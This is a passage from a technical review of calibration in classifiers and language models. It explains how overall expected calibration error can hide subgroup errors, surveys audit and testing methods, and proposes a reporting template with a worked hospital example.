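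Without the penalty, $\phi$ could do better by placing every training input far from the others. Each local average would then be a single residual, and the mean square would be 0.16, but the differences would mostly reflect chance in individual outcomes. To prevent this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add up the weights $K(x, x_i)$ around each input, which gives a rough count of its neighbours, and penalise any total below 20.

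Kobalczyk and van der Schaar choose the penalty strength and the width $\sigma$ by adding the estimated errors to the confidences on validation data and picking the settings with the lowest Brier score. For each test input, they average only the residuals of training examples, so the input's outcome never influences the error estimate for that input.

They first tried the method on the artificial data described earlier, in which one of three clusters was overconfident, one was underconfident and one was correct. The method wasn't given the clusters or the true probabilities, but its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors on test data. This shows that it found the right pattern, though not necessarily the right magnitudes, because halving every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged.

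In a second test, the error varied in waves across the inputs. The estimates were least accurate when the waves were both small and closely spaced. A neural network trained to predict the residuals directly failed completely on closely spaced waves, even when the errors were large.

### Hidden regions in twelve language models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then studied 12 language models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and MedMCQA, which covers medicine. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model predicts which of two responses a person preferred.

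For each of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, they formed two slices of test examples, one with estimated errors below −0.05 and the other with estimated errors above +0.05. They measured calibration in each slice with smooth ECE, which averages over nearby confidences instead of using bins. The gap is the smooth ECE of the worse slice minus that of the whole test set.

The gap was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that the worse slice in those 18 pairs held 41% of the test examples on average. However, in their separate table of bootstrap estimates, the slices for the same pairs average only about 26% and range from 0.7% to 48%. Most of the slices are substantial according to both sets of figures, but their typical size is uncertain.

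Since the method looks for slices with large errors, it could find some in pure noise. To check this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the labels of the training and validation examples and repeated the whole search 20 times for each of six pairs:

| Benchmark and model | Gap with real labels | Average gap with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
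| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real gap was clearly larger every time, which is good evidence that these six models have hidden errors. But shuffled labels produced an average gap of 0.063 in one case, so a gap of 0.06 is not convincing by itself. This check did not cover the other pairs. The results were fairly stable when the search started from different random settings, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.98 for the estimated errors from different runs.

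On HH-RLHF, the score is the probability that the first response is preferred. A model that is merely overconfident will overestimate this probability when it predicts the first response and underestimate it when it predicts the second. Errors of both signs on this benchmark are therefore weaker evidence of hidden regions than the gap in smooth ECE. HH-RLHF accounts for 7 of the 18 pairs with large gaps.

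The study covers only base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose them because their confidences are more spread out. Outcomes also had to be binary, so the results do not extend to open-ended answers that are partly right. The method does not describe the regions it finds. On MMLU-Pro, the regions for Qwen3-8B mixed questions from different subjects, so someone would have to read examples to work out what the questions in each region had in common.

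### Confirming a region on new data

The most direct protection against false discoveries is to find regions in one dataset and measure their errors in another. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, build an audit that does this. On the first dataset, the discovery sample, they train a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome. The audit counts two inputs as similar if many trees sort them into the same final branch, and it groups similar inputs into "pockets".

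They then fix the pockets and measure the average signed error in each one on a separate audit sample. They make the confidence intervals wide enough to hold for all the pockets at once. A pocket must have at least 100 audit observations and, for a yes-or-no outcome, at least 10 expected cases of each kind. The audit lists pockets below these minimums as untested, so that readers don't mistake a shortage of data for good calibration. A narrow interval around zero is evidence against a large average error. If it runs from −0.02 to +0.03, the pocket's average error is unlikely to exceed 0.03.

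In one application, Modenesi and colleagues used synthetic data based on an algorithm that selects patients for extra care, and converted its score into a prediction of chronic illness. They detected no overall error, but the predictions were too low for the sickest third of the records and too high for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in the sickest third, and a gap between Black and white patients remained within it. Comparing the two groups' overall averages would not have separated these two problems. Modenesi and colleagues also found local errors in opposite directions in two recalibrated chest X-ray classifiers that had no detectable overall error.

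They tested the audit in simulations with planted errors. When the error affected everyone in one region, the audit located errors of the smaller of two sizes better than every alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios. It did worse than a search based on the classifier's residuals when the error depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome, because a forest trained to predict the outcome makes little use of such features. The residual-based search of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar does not have this weakness, but its regions are specific to one model, whereas the same pockets can be used to compare several models. Opposite errors can still cancel inside a pocket, as in any other group.

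### Testing for any miscalibrated subgroup

Small datasets may not allow us to say which subgroup is affected, but they may still show that one exists. Feng and colleagues designed a test for this. Its null hypothesis is that the predicted risk is within a chosen tolerance of the true risk for everyone. The version for underestimated risk works as follows:

1. Fit several models to one part of the data to predict where the classifier's risk is too low.
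2. Sort the remaining people by this predicted error, largest first.
3. Go down the list and keep a running total of actual minus predicted outcomes, giving more weight to people with a larger predicted error.
4. Compare the highest point of the running total with the highest points from simulations in which the classifier's error is exactly at the tolerance.

Sorting makes small subgroups easier to detect. Ignoring the weights, suppose the classifier predicts 20 deaths among the first 100 people on the list and 30 occur, then predicts 90 among the next 900 and 90 occur. The running total of excess deaths peaks at 10 after the first 100 people, which is 2.5 times its standard error of 4. After all 1,000 people, the total is still 10, but its standard error has grown to nearly 10, so the excess is only about 1 standard error.

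The simulations in the last step search for the highest point in the same way, so they account for the freedom to stop anywhere on the list. They also keep the false-alarm rate at the chosen level even if the models from the first step are poor, although poor models make a real error harder to detect. Trying more models reduces the test's power only slightly, because the number of models affects power only through its logarithm.

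Feng and colleagues applied the test to the hospital mortality model, a random forest trained on 250,000 patients. With a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points and at most 8,000 patients for the audit, the test detected underestimated risk in up to 100% of repeated trials. They found little evidence of overestimation. To identify the variables involved, they shuffled one variable at a time and measured how far the test statistic fell. It fell most for age and predicted risk, which led them to the patients under 60 with high predicted risk.

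In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) applied the test to the skin-cancer model that won a 2020 competition. They tested for overestimated and underestimated risk on the competition's 10,982 images and on 603 images from a New York cancer centre, and the test rejected calibration every time. On the competition images, the statistic was 127.33 for overestimation and 8.45 for underestimation. Age was the most important variable after the prediction itself.

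The test also rejects a model that overestimates everyone's risk, which an ordinary reliability diagram would reveal, so these rejections do not show that errors were cancelling. Dominique and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, so with enough data even a trivial error would lead to rejection. The statistic for overestimation depends on how many patients contribute to it as well as on the size of the error, so its large value does not show that the error is large. A rejection would be more informative if the tolerance were based on the size of error that would change a clinical decision.

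### The limit on any search

When each input has only one outcome, no search can determine the true probability $q$ for every input without assumptions about how $q$ varies. Barber (2020) proves this in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* for data in which any exact input has zero probability of recurring, as with photographs or detailed medical records.

We cannot tell from a list of confidences and outcomes whether every input has the same true probability of being classified correctly. Knowing the inputs may not help either if no input appears twice. We would see the same kind of data whether every prediction had a 0.8 chance of being correct, or 80% of the inputs were certain to be classified correctly and the rest were certain to be misclassified, with no pattern to which were which.

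Barber considers methods that give an interval for $q$ at each new input, where the interval contains $q$ at least 90% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. Such a method has to allow for the second possibility, where $q$ is always 0 or 1. She proves that its interval must therefore contain the actual outcome, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. Her formula gives a minimum average length for these intervals, which more data does not lower. The minimum is 0.75 if the true probability is 0.8 for every input, and 0.9 if it is 0.5 for every input. An interval from 0 to 1, which always contains $q$ but gives no information about it, has a length of 1.

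Despite this result, we can still estimate average accuracy in a region that contains many inputs, as all the methods above do. The result is also consistent with the test of Feng and colleagues, which only checks whether there is enough evidence to reject calibration. When the test fails to reject, the classifier may still have errors that the fitted models did not predict or that the sample was too small to reveal.

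Estimating $q$ for individual inputs requires either more outcomes per input or an assumption, for example that similar inputs have similar true probabilities. Kernel averaging relies on that assumption, so the quality of its estimates is limited by the quality of the learned similarity measure. Barber's limit also does not apply when inputs repeat. If a record contains only age in years and sex, thousands of patients can share it, and the classifier's accuracy on those patients directly estimates $q$ for that age and sex.

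## What to report besides expected calibration error

### What a zero error guarantees

A classifier with an ECE of zero is useful even if its confidence is wrong for every input. Anyone who bases decisions on the confidence alone can treat it as the probability that the prediction is correct, as long as the mix of inputs stays the same.

Suppose acting on a prediction gains 0.35 if the prediction is correct and loses 0.65 if it is wrong, while not acting neither gains nor loses anything. If the prediction is correct with probability $q$, the expected gain from acting is $0.35q - 0.65(1-q) = q - 0.65$, so acting is worthwhile when $q$ is above 0.65. The earlier classifier gives every input a confidence of 0.7, although $q$ is 0.6 for half of the inputs and 0.8 for the other half.

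| Decision | Average gain per case |
|---|---|
| Never act | 0 |
| Act on every input | 0.05 |
| Act only on the inputs with $q = 0.8$ | 0.075 |

Someone who sees only the 0.7 cannot do better than 0.05. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. The best rule that uses only the confidence is to replace each confidence with the accuracy at that confidence, then act if that accuracy is above the break-even probability. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the replacement leaves every confidence the same.

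The missing 0.025 is the cost of not distinguishing the two halves. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also derive bounds on this cost. Let $c$ be the accuracy at a given confidence, $t$ the break-even probability and $V$ the variance of $q$ at that confidence. If the gain from a correct prediction and the loss from a wrong one add up to 1, as they do here, then

$$\max(0,\, V - V_0) \;\le\; \text{cost} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{V + (c-t)^2} - |c-t|\right)$$

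where $V_0$ is $(1-c)(c-t)$ if $c$ is at least $t$, and $c(t-c)$ otherwise. In the example, $V$ is 0.01 and the bounds are 0 and 0.031.

The hidden error matters most when accuracy is close to the break-even point. If that point were 0.7, the loss from the error would be 0.05. If it were 0.5, there would be no loss, because acting would be the right choice for both halves.

A large ECE can also be harmless. If a classifier's confidence is always 0.95 and it is right 75% of the time, its ECE is 0.20, but both numbers lead to the same decision when the break-even point for acting is 0.65. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pre-trained models on 14 hate-speech datasets, with 11 break-even points, and found that ECE was a very poor guide to how much recalibration improved decisions. Their estimate of how much miscalibration worsened decisions explained 88% of the variation in the improvement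 from isotonic regression. Their estimate of how much grouping loss worsened decisions explained about half of the variation in the improvement from further training, while ECE, the Brier score and AUROC each explained at most a tenth. These results cover only one kind of task.

### When the mix of inputs changes

The guarantee holds only for the mix of inputs on which calibration was measured. Suppose the inputs with $q = 0.6$ grow from 50% to 80% of the total. Accuracy falls to 0.64, but the classifier still states 0.7, so a user who acts on every prediction now loses 0.01 per case. A user who acted only on the other inputs would still gain 0.03 per case.

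A user who knew the accuracy in each group could have predicted this loss by recalculating the average for the new mix. That calculation assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same, which may not be true in a new setting. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for coronary artery disease developed at 18 European and American centres, where 31% of the patients had the disease. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% had it. The higher rate alone would have made the model's risk estimates too low on average, but they were too high.

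### Is average calibration enough?

Some researchers argue that developers should aim for average calibration because calibration for every kind of input is unattainable. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) make this case in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*. They distinguish four levels:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the overall event rate |
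| Weak | The predictions are also neither too extreme nor too moderate overall |
| Moderate | The event rate equals the predicted risk at every predicted risk |
| Strong | The event rate equals the predicted risk for every combination of predictor values |

Here, "perfect calibration" of a classifier's confidence means moderate calibration. Strong calibration would require a model that captures every interaction between predictors. Van Calster and colleagues warn that pursuing it leads to complex models that fit chance patterns in the data.

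Strong calibration is also hard to check. In one set of simulations, four predictors with three values each gave 81 combinations. With 100 test patients, many combinations had only one patient, so their observed event rate could only be 0 or 1. Even a correctly specified model fitted to 10,000 patients and tested on another 10,000 showed visible deviations, which nearly vanished with 10 million patients in each set.

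They also prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are, on average, at least as good as always acting or never acting. At confidence $s$, acting gains $s-t$ on average, so the user acts only if $s-t$ is positive and otherwise gains zero. This can't be worse than gaining $s-t$ every time or zero every time.

However, this guarantee may not hold within a subgroup. In the decision example, acting on every input gains 0.05 on average but loses 0.05 per case among the inputs with $q=0.6$, so for that group using the classifier is worse than never acting. In simulations by Van Calster and colleagues, the true model also led to better decisions than a moderately calibrated one.

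Strong calibration is impossible, so it is unreasonable to demand it, but large, identifiable groups are still worth checking. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* by Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) describes calibration plots for subgroups as an intermediate approach. It includes separate plots by menopausal status for its example, an ovarian cancer model.

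### Results by group and for the worst group

Kelly and Smyth, like Yan and Guo, favour keeping ECE and adding results by variable or domain, so that users can see which inputs have unreliable confidence. The main objection is that small groups give noisy results. For a calibration curve, the 2016 paper suggests at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a group needs about 4,000 predictions to contain 200 mistakes.

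For smaller groups, the same paper recommends two simpler measures, the calibration intercept and slope, which need about 100 cases of each kind. The slope is the number $b$ in the fitted relationship

$$\text{log-odds of being correct} = a + b \times \text{log-odds of the confidence}$$

A slope below 1 means the confidences are too extreme. For example, with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, predictions at confidence 0.9 are right 75% of the time. The calibration intercept is the value of $a$ when $b$ is fixed at 1, and it shows whether confidence is too low or too high overall.

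Even the sign of these measures can be confusing. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* checked a hospital model by race, gender, facility and type of insurance, and corrected for the number of comparisons. It describes a positive intercept as overestimated risk, whereas Van Calster and colleagues, whose hierarchy it follows, describe it as underestimated risk. The second interpretation fits the formula above. A calibration report should therefore state which sign means overconfidence.

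Another proposal is to report either the error in the worst group, as Hansen and colleagues did, or the multicalibration error, because an average can hide a large error in a small group. For example, a gap of 0.5 in a group that makes up 1% of inputs adds only 0.005 to VECE.

However, the worst-group figure depends on which groups are checked. A developer who checks five groups will usually report a smaller maximum than one who checks 500 for the same classifier. The figure is also sensitive to noise, as explained in the previous section. Comparisons between models therefore need the same groups and test data. A report should also state whether it multiplies each gap by the group's share of the data, as some definitions of multicalibration error do. This would turn the gap of 0.5 into 0.005.

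### Proper scores and the value of decisions

Proper scores include the hidden error without requiring a list of groups. In the decision example, replacing the constant 0.7 with the true probabilities lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20. However, a single score does not separate the hidden error from irreducible loss.

This is less of a problem when comparing two classifiers that make the same kind of prediction on the same test data. The irreducible part is then the same for both and cancels in the difference. Van Calster and colleagues recommend proper scores for such comparisons, although they find the individual values hard to interpret. One can also scale the Brier score against a constant predictor:

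$$\text{scaled Brier score} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{a(1-a)}$$

where $a$ is the share of correct predictions. The result is 0 for a predictor that always states $a$ and 1 for one that is always certain and right. In the example, it rises from 0 to about 0.05.

ECE and a proper score can rank models in opposite orders. This happened with the three models that Yan and Guo trained only to make decisions:

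| Parameters | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy on the most confident 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.27% | 0.224 | 92.5% |
| 2 billion | 0.64% | 0.213 | 93.2% |
| 4 billion | 1.00% | 0.191 | 94.7% |

These Brier scores are sums over all the possible answers. The smallest model has the lowest ECE, but the largest has the best Brier score and the highest accuracy when the least confident fifth of answers go to a person. Part of the largest model's advantage is its higher overall accuracy, but Yan and Guo found that it was also better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be wrong.

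A proper score does not show whether a classifier is good enough for a particular decision. For medical models, Van Calster and colleagues therefore also recommend net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last factor is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. At a threshold of 10%, it is 1/9, so the harm of nine unnecessary operations equals the benefit of one necessary operation.

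They illustrate this with the ovarian cancer model, tested on 894 women, using a 10% risk threshold for more extensive surgery. The model correctly selected 414 women with malignant tumours and wrongly selected 164 with benign ones. Its net benefit was 0.44, slightly better than the 0.43 from giving everyone the more extensive surgery, even though there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

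### Testing whether confidences are coherent

Matta and colleagues propose testing whether a language model's confidences are coherent, meaning that they fit together as probabilities. Their tests include three conditions:

- The confidences for all the possible answers to a question should add up to 1.
- For a question with two steps, the confidence should equal the confidence in the first step multiplied by the confidence in the second, given a correct first step.
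- The confidence for the whole question should not exceed the confidence for the second step alone when the first answer is supplied.

They also tested whether rewording a question or answer changes the confidence. When they asked a Qwen model to state its confidence, the sum in the first condition differed from 1 by about 5 on average. When they measured confidence by the agreement among 16 sampled answers, the model violated the third condition on 31% of questions. Some of these violations may be due to chance, because the standard error with 16 samples can be as large as 0.125.

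Coherence tests can expose a constant predictor. If it gives each of three mutually exclusive answers a confidence of 0.7, the total is 2.1, when it should be at most 1. These tests don't require knowing the right answers.

But coherence can't replace results by group. In the decision example, a confidence of 0.7 that a prediction is correct and 0.3 that it is wrong is coherent, yet both numbers are off by 0.1 for every input. Good coherence results can also be misleading. The Qwen model's stated confidences violated the third condition on only 4.9% of questions because nearly all the confidences were close to 1.

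In an experiment by Matta and colleagues, asking a Llama model to reason step by step reduced its calibration error by 22% and its average violation of the second condition by 41%. This is evidence against their suggestion that calibration and coherence are unrelated. The two can improve together, but measuring one does not replace measuring the other.

### Current reporting practice

Matta and colleagues note that Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, reports calibration error as a central metric. It uses the root-mean-square version, which allows the same cancellation as ECE. The nine company reports mentioned earlier gave no calibration figures.

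Michael and colleagues report both ECE and the signed difference between confidence and accuracy for 11 language models, with separate results for six sets of questions. The models were overconfident on average, with 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

Unlike most tests, LifeEval uses a task for which the true probabilities are known. Given a person's sex and current age, a model predicts the age at death and gives a probability that the prediction is within a certain number of years. US life tables provide the actual probability for people of that sex and age. When the prediction had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%.

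LifeEval also shows why an overall signed gap is not enough. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly underconfident on average, with a mean confidence of 53.1% and a mean score of 54.5%. But its confidence rose relative to its score as questions became harder. According to the fitted trend, the gap changed by about 14 points between questions where the best possible guess had a 90% chance of being right and those where it had a 10% chance.

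Many medical studies still don't report calibration. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a review of 69 studies, found that only 31 reported any calibration measure. Its table of leading models labels several "well calibrated" and lists an overall ECE, a Brier score and a Hosmer–Lemeshow test result for each. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test checks whether the gaps between predicted and observed rates in the bins are larger than chance would explain. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because it doesn't show the size or direction of the error and often misses errors in small samples.

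The reporting guideline *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* recommends that researchers choose their measures in advance, report confidence intervals, and assess calibration with a plot or with measures such as the slope and intercept. However, a plot that pools all subgroups would still miss subgroup errors that cancel out at the same confidence.

### A good example from 2026

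Yan and Guo report most of what a reader needs to detect cancellation. Besides pooled and per-domain ECE, they give the size of each domain, two proper scores, and results before and after temperature scaling on the same predictions. They also describe the direction of the error in most domains.

Yan and Guo calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole source records instead of individual test questions. Several questions can come from the same record, so one error in interpreting it may make a model's answers to all of them wrong. For general questions, resampling records gave a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points for accuracy, more than four times the figure from treating the questions as independent.

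Even results by domain can hide a large error in one source of data. In the same study, the largest decision-only model had an ECE of 2.9% on general questions, but 22.6% on the 3,151 of them that came from a product catalogue. Chance alone would produce an ECE of only about 3% in a group of that size. Because these questions make up about 3% of the domain, they can add at most 0.7 points to its ECE.

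Yan and Guo tested 55 sources for changes in accuracy between model sizes, and they say they did not correct for the number of tests. Their analysis would have been more complete if they had published the calibration error for every source.

### A reporting template

A calibration report should include the following:

1. **Test mix.** Say where and when the test data came from, what share each kind of input makes up, and how this differs from the intended use. For a language model, also say how its confidence was measured.
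2. **Binning.** Give the number of bins, their edges and the number of predictions in each. Repeat the calculation with a different number of bins.
3. **Signed gap.** Give accuracy minus average confidence, overall and by group, and explain the sign in words. Add a calibration plot for each group with enough data.
4. **Group sizes and intervals.** Give the numbers of correct and wrong predictions and a 95% interval for each gap. Resample related inputs together, and list groups that were too small to assess.
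5. **Variables examined.** List every variable, including those that showed no error. Separate variables chosen in advance from those found by searching, and confirm the latter on new data.
6. **A proper score.** Give the Brier score or negative log-likelihood, state which version it is, and compare it with the score of a constant predictor.
7. **Recalibration.** Name the method and the data used to fit it. Give all of the results above before and after recalibration, on the same test predictions.

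If the classifier supports a known decision, the report should also give the break-even probability and the average gain or loss from acting, overall and by group.

The following invented example uses 4,000 scans from two hospitals. The researchers chose hospital as a variable in advance. The classifier first gave every scan a confidence of 0.8, and recalibration on separate data lowered this to 0.7. All the predictions fall into one bin. Negative gaps mean overconfidence.

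| | All scans | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct / wrong | 2,800 / 1,200 | 1,200 / 800 | 1,600 / 400 |
| ECE before | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| ECE after | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Signed gap before | −0.10 ± 0.01 | −0.20 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.02 |
| Signed gap after | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.10 ± 0.02 | +0.10 ± 0.02 |
| Brier score before | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
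| Brier score after | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Gain per case from acting above 0.65 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.15 |

A constant predictor set to the overall accuracy has a Brier score of 0.21, the same as the recalibrated classifier's. The last row is the same before and after recalibration because 0.8 and 0.7 are both above 0.65. Hospital A would lose 0.05 per case by acting on these predictions, even with an overall ECE of zero.
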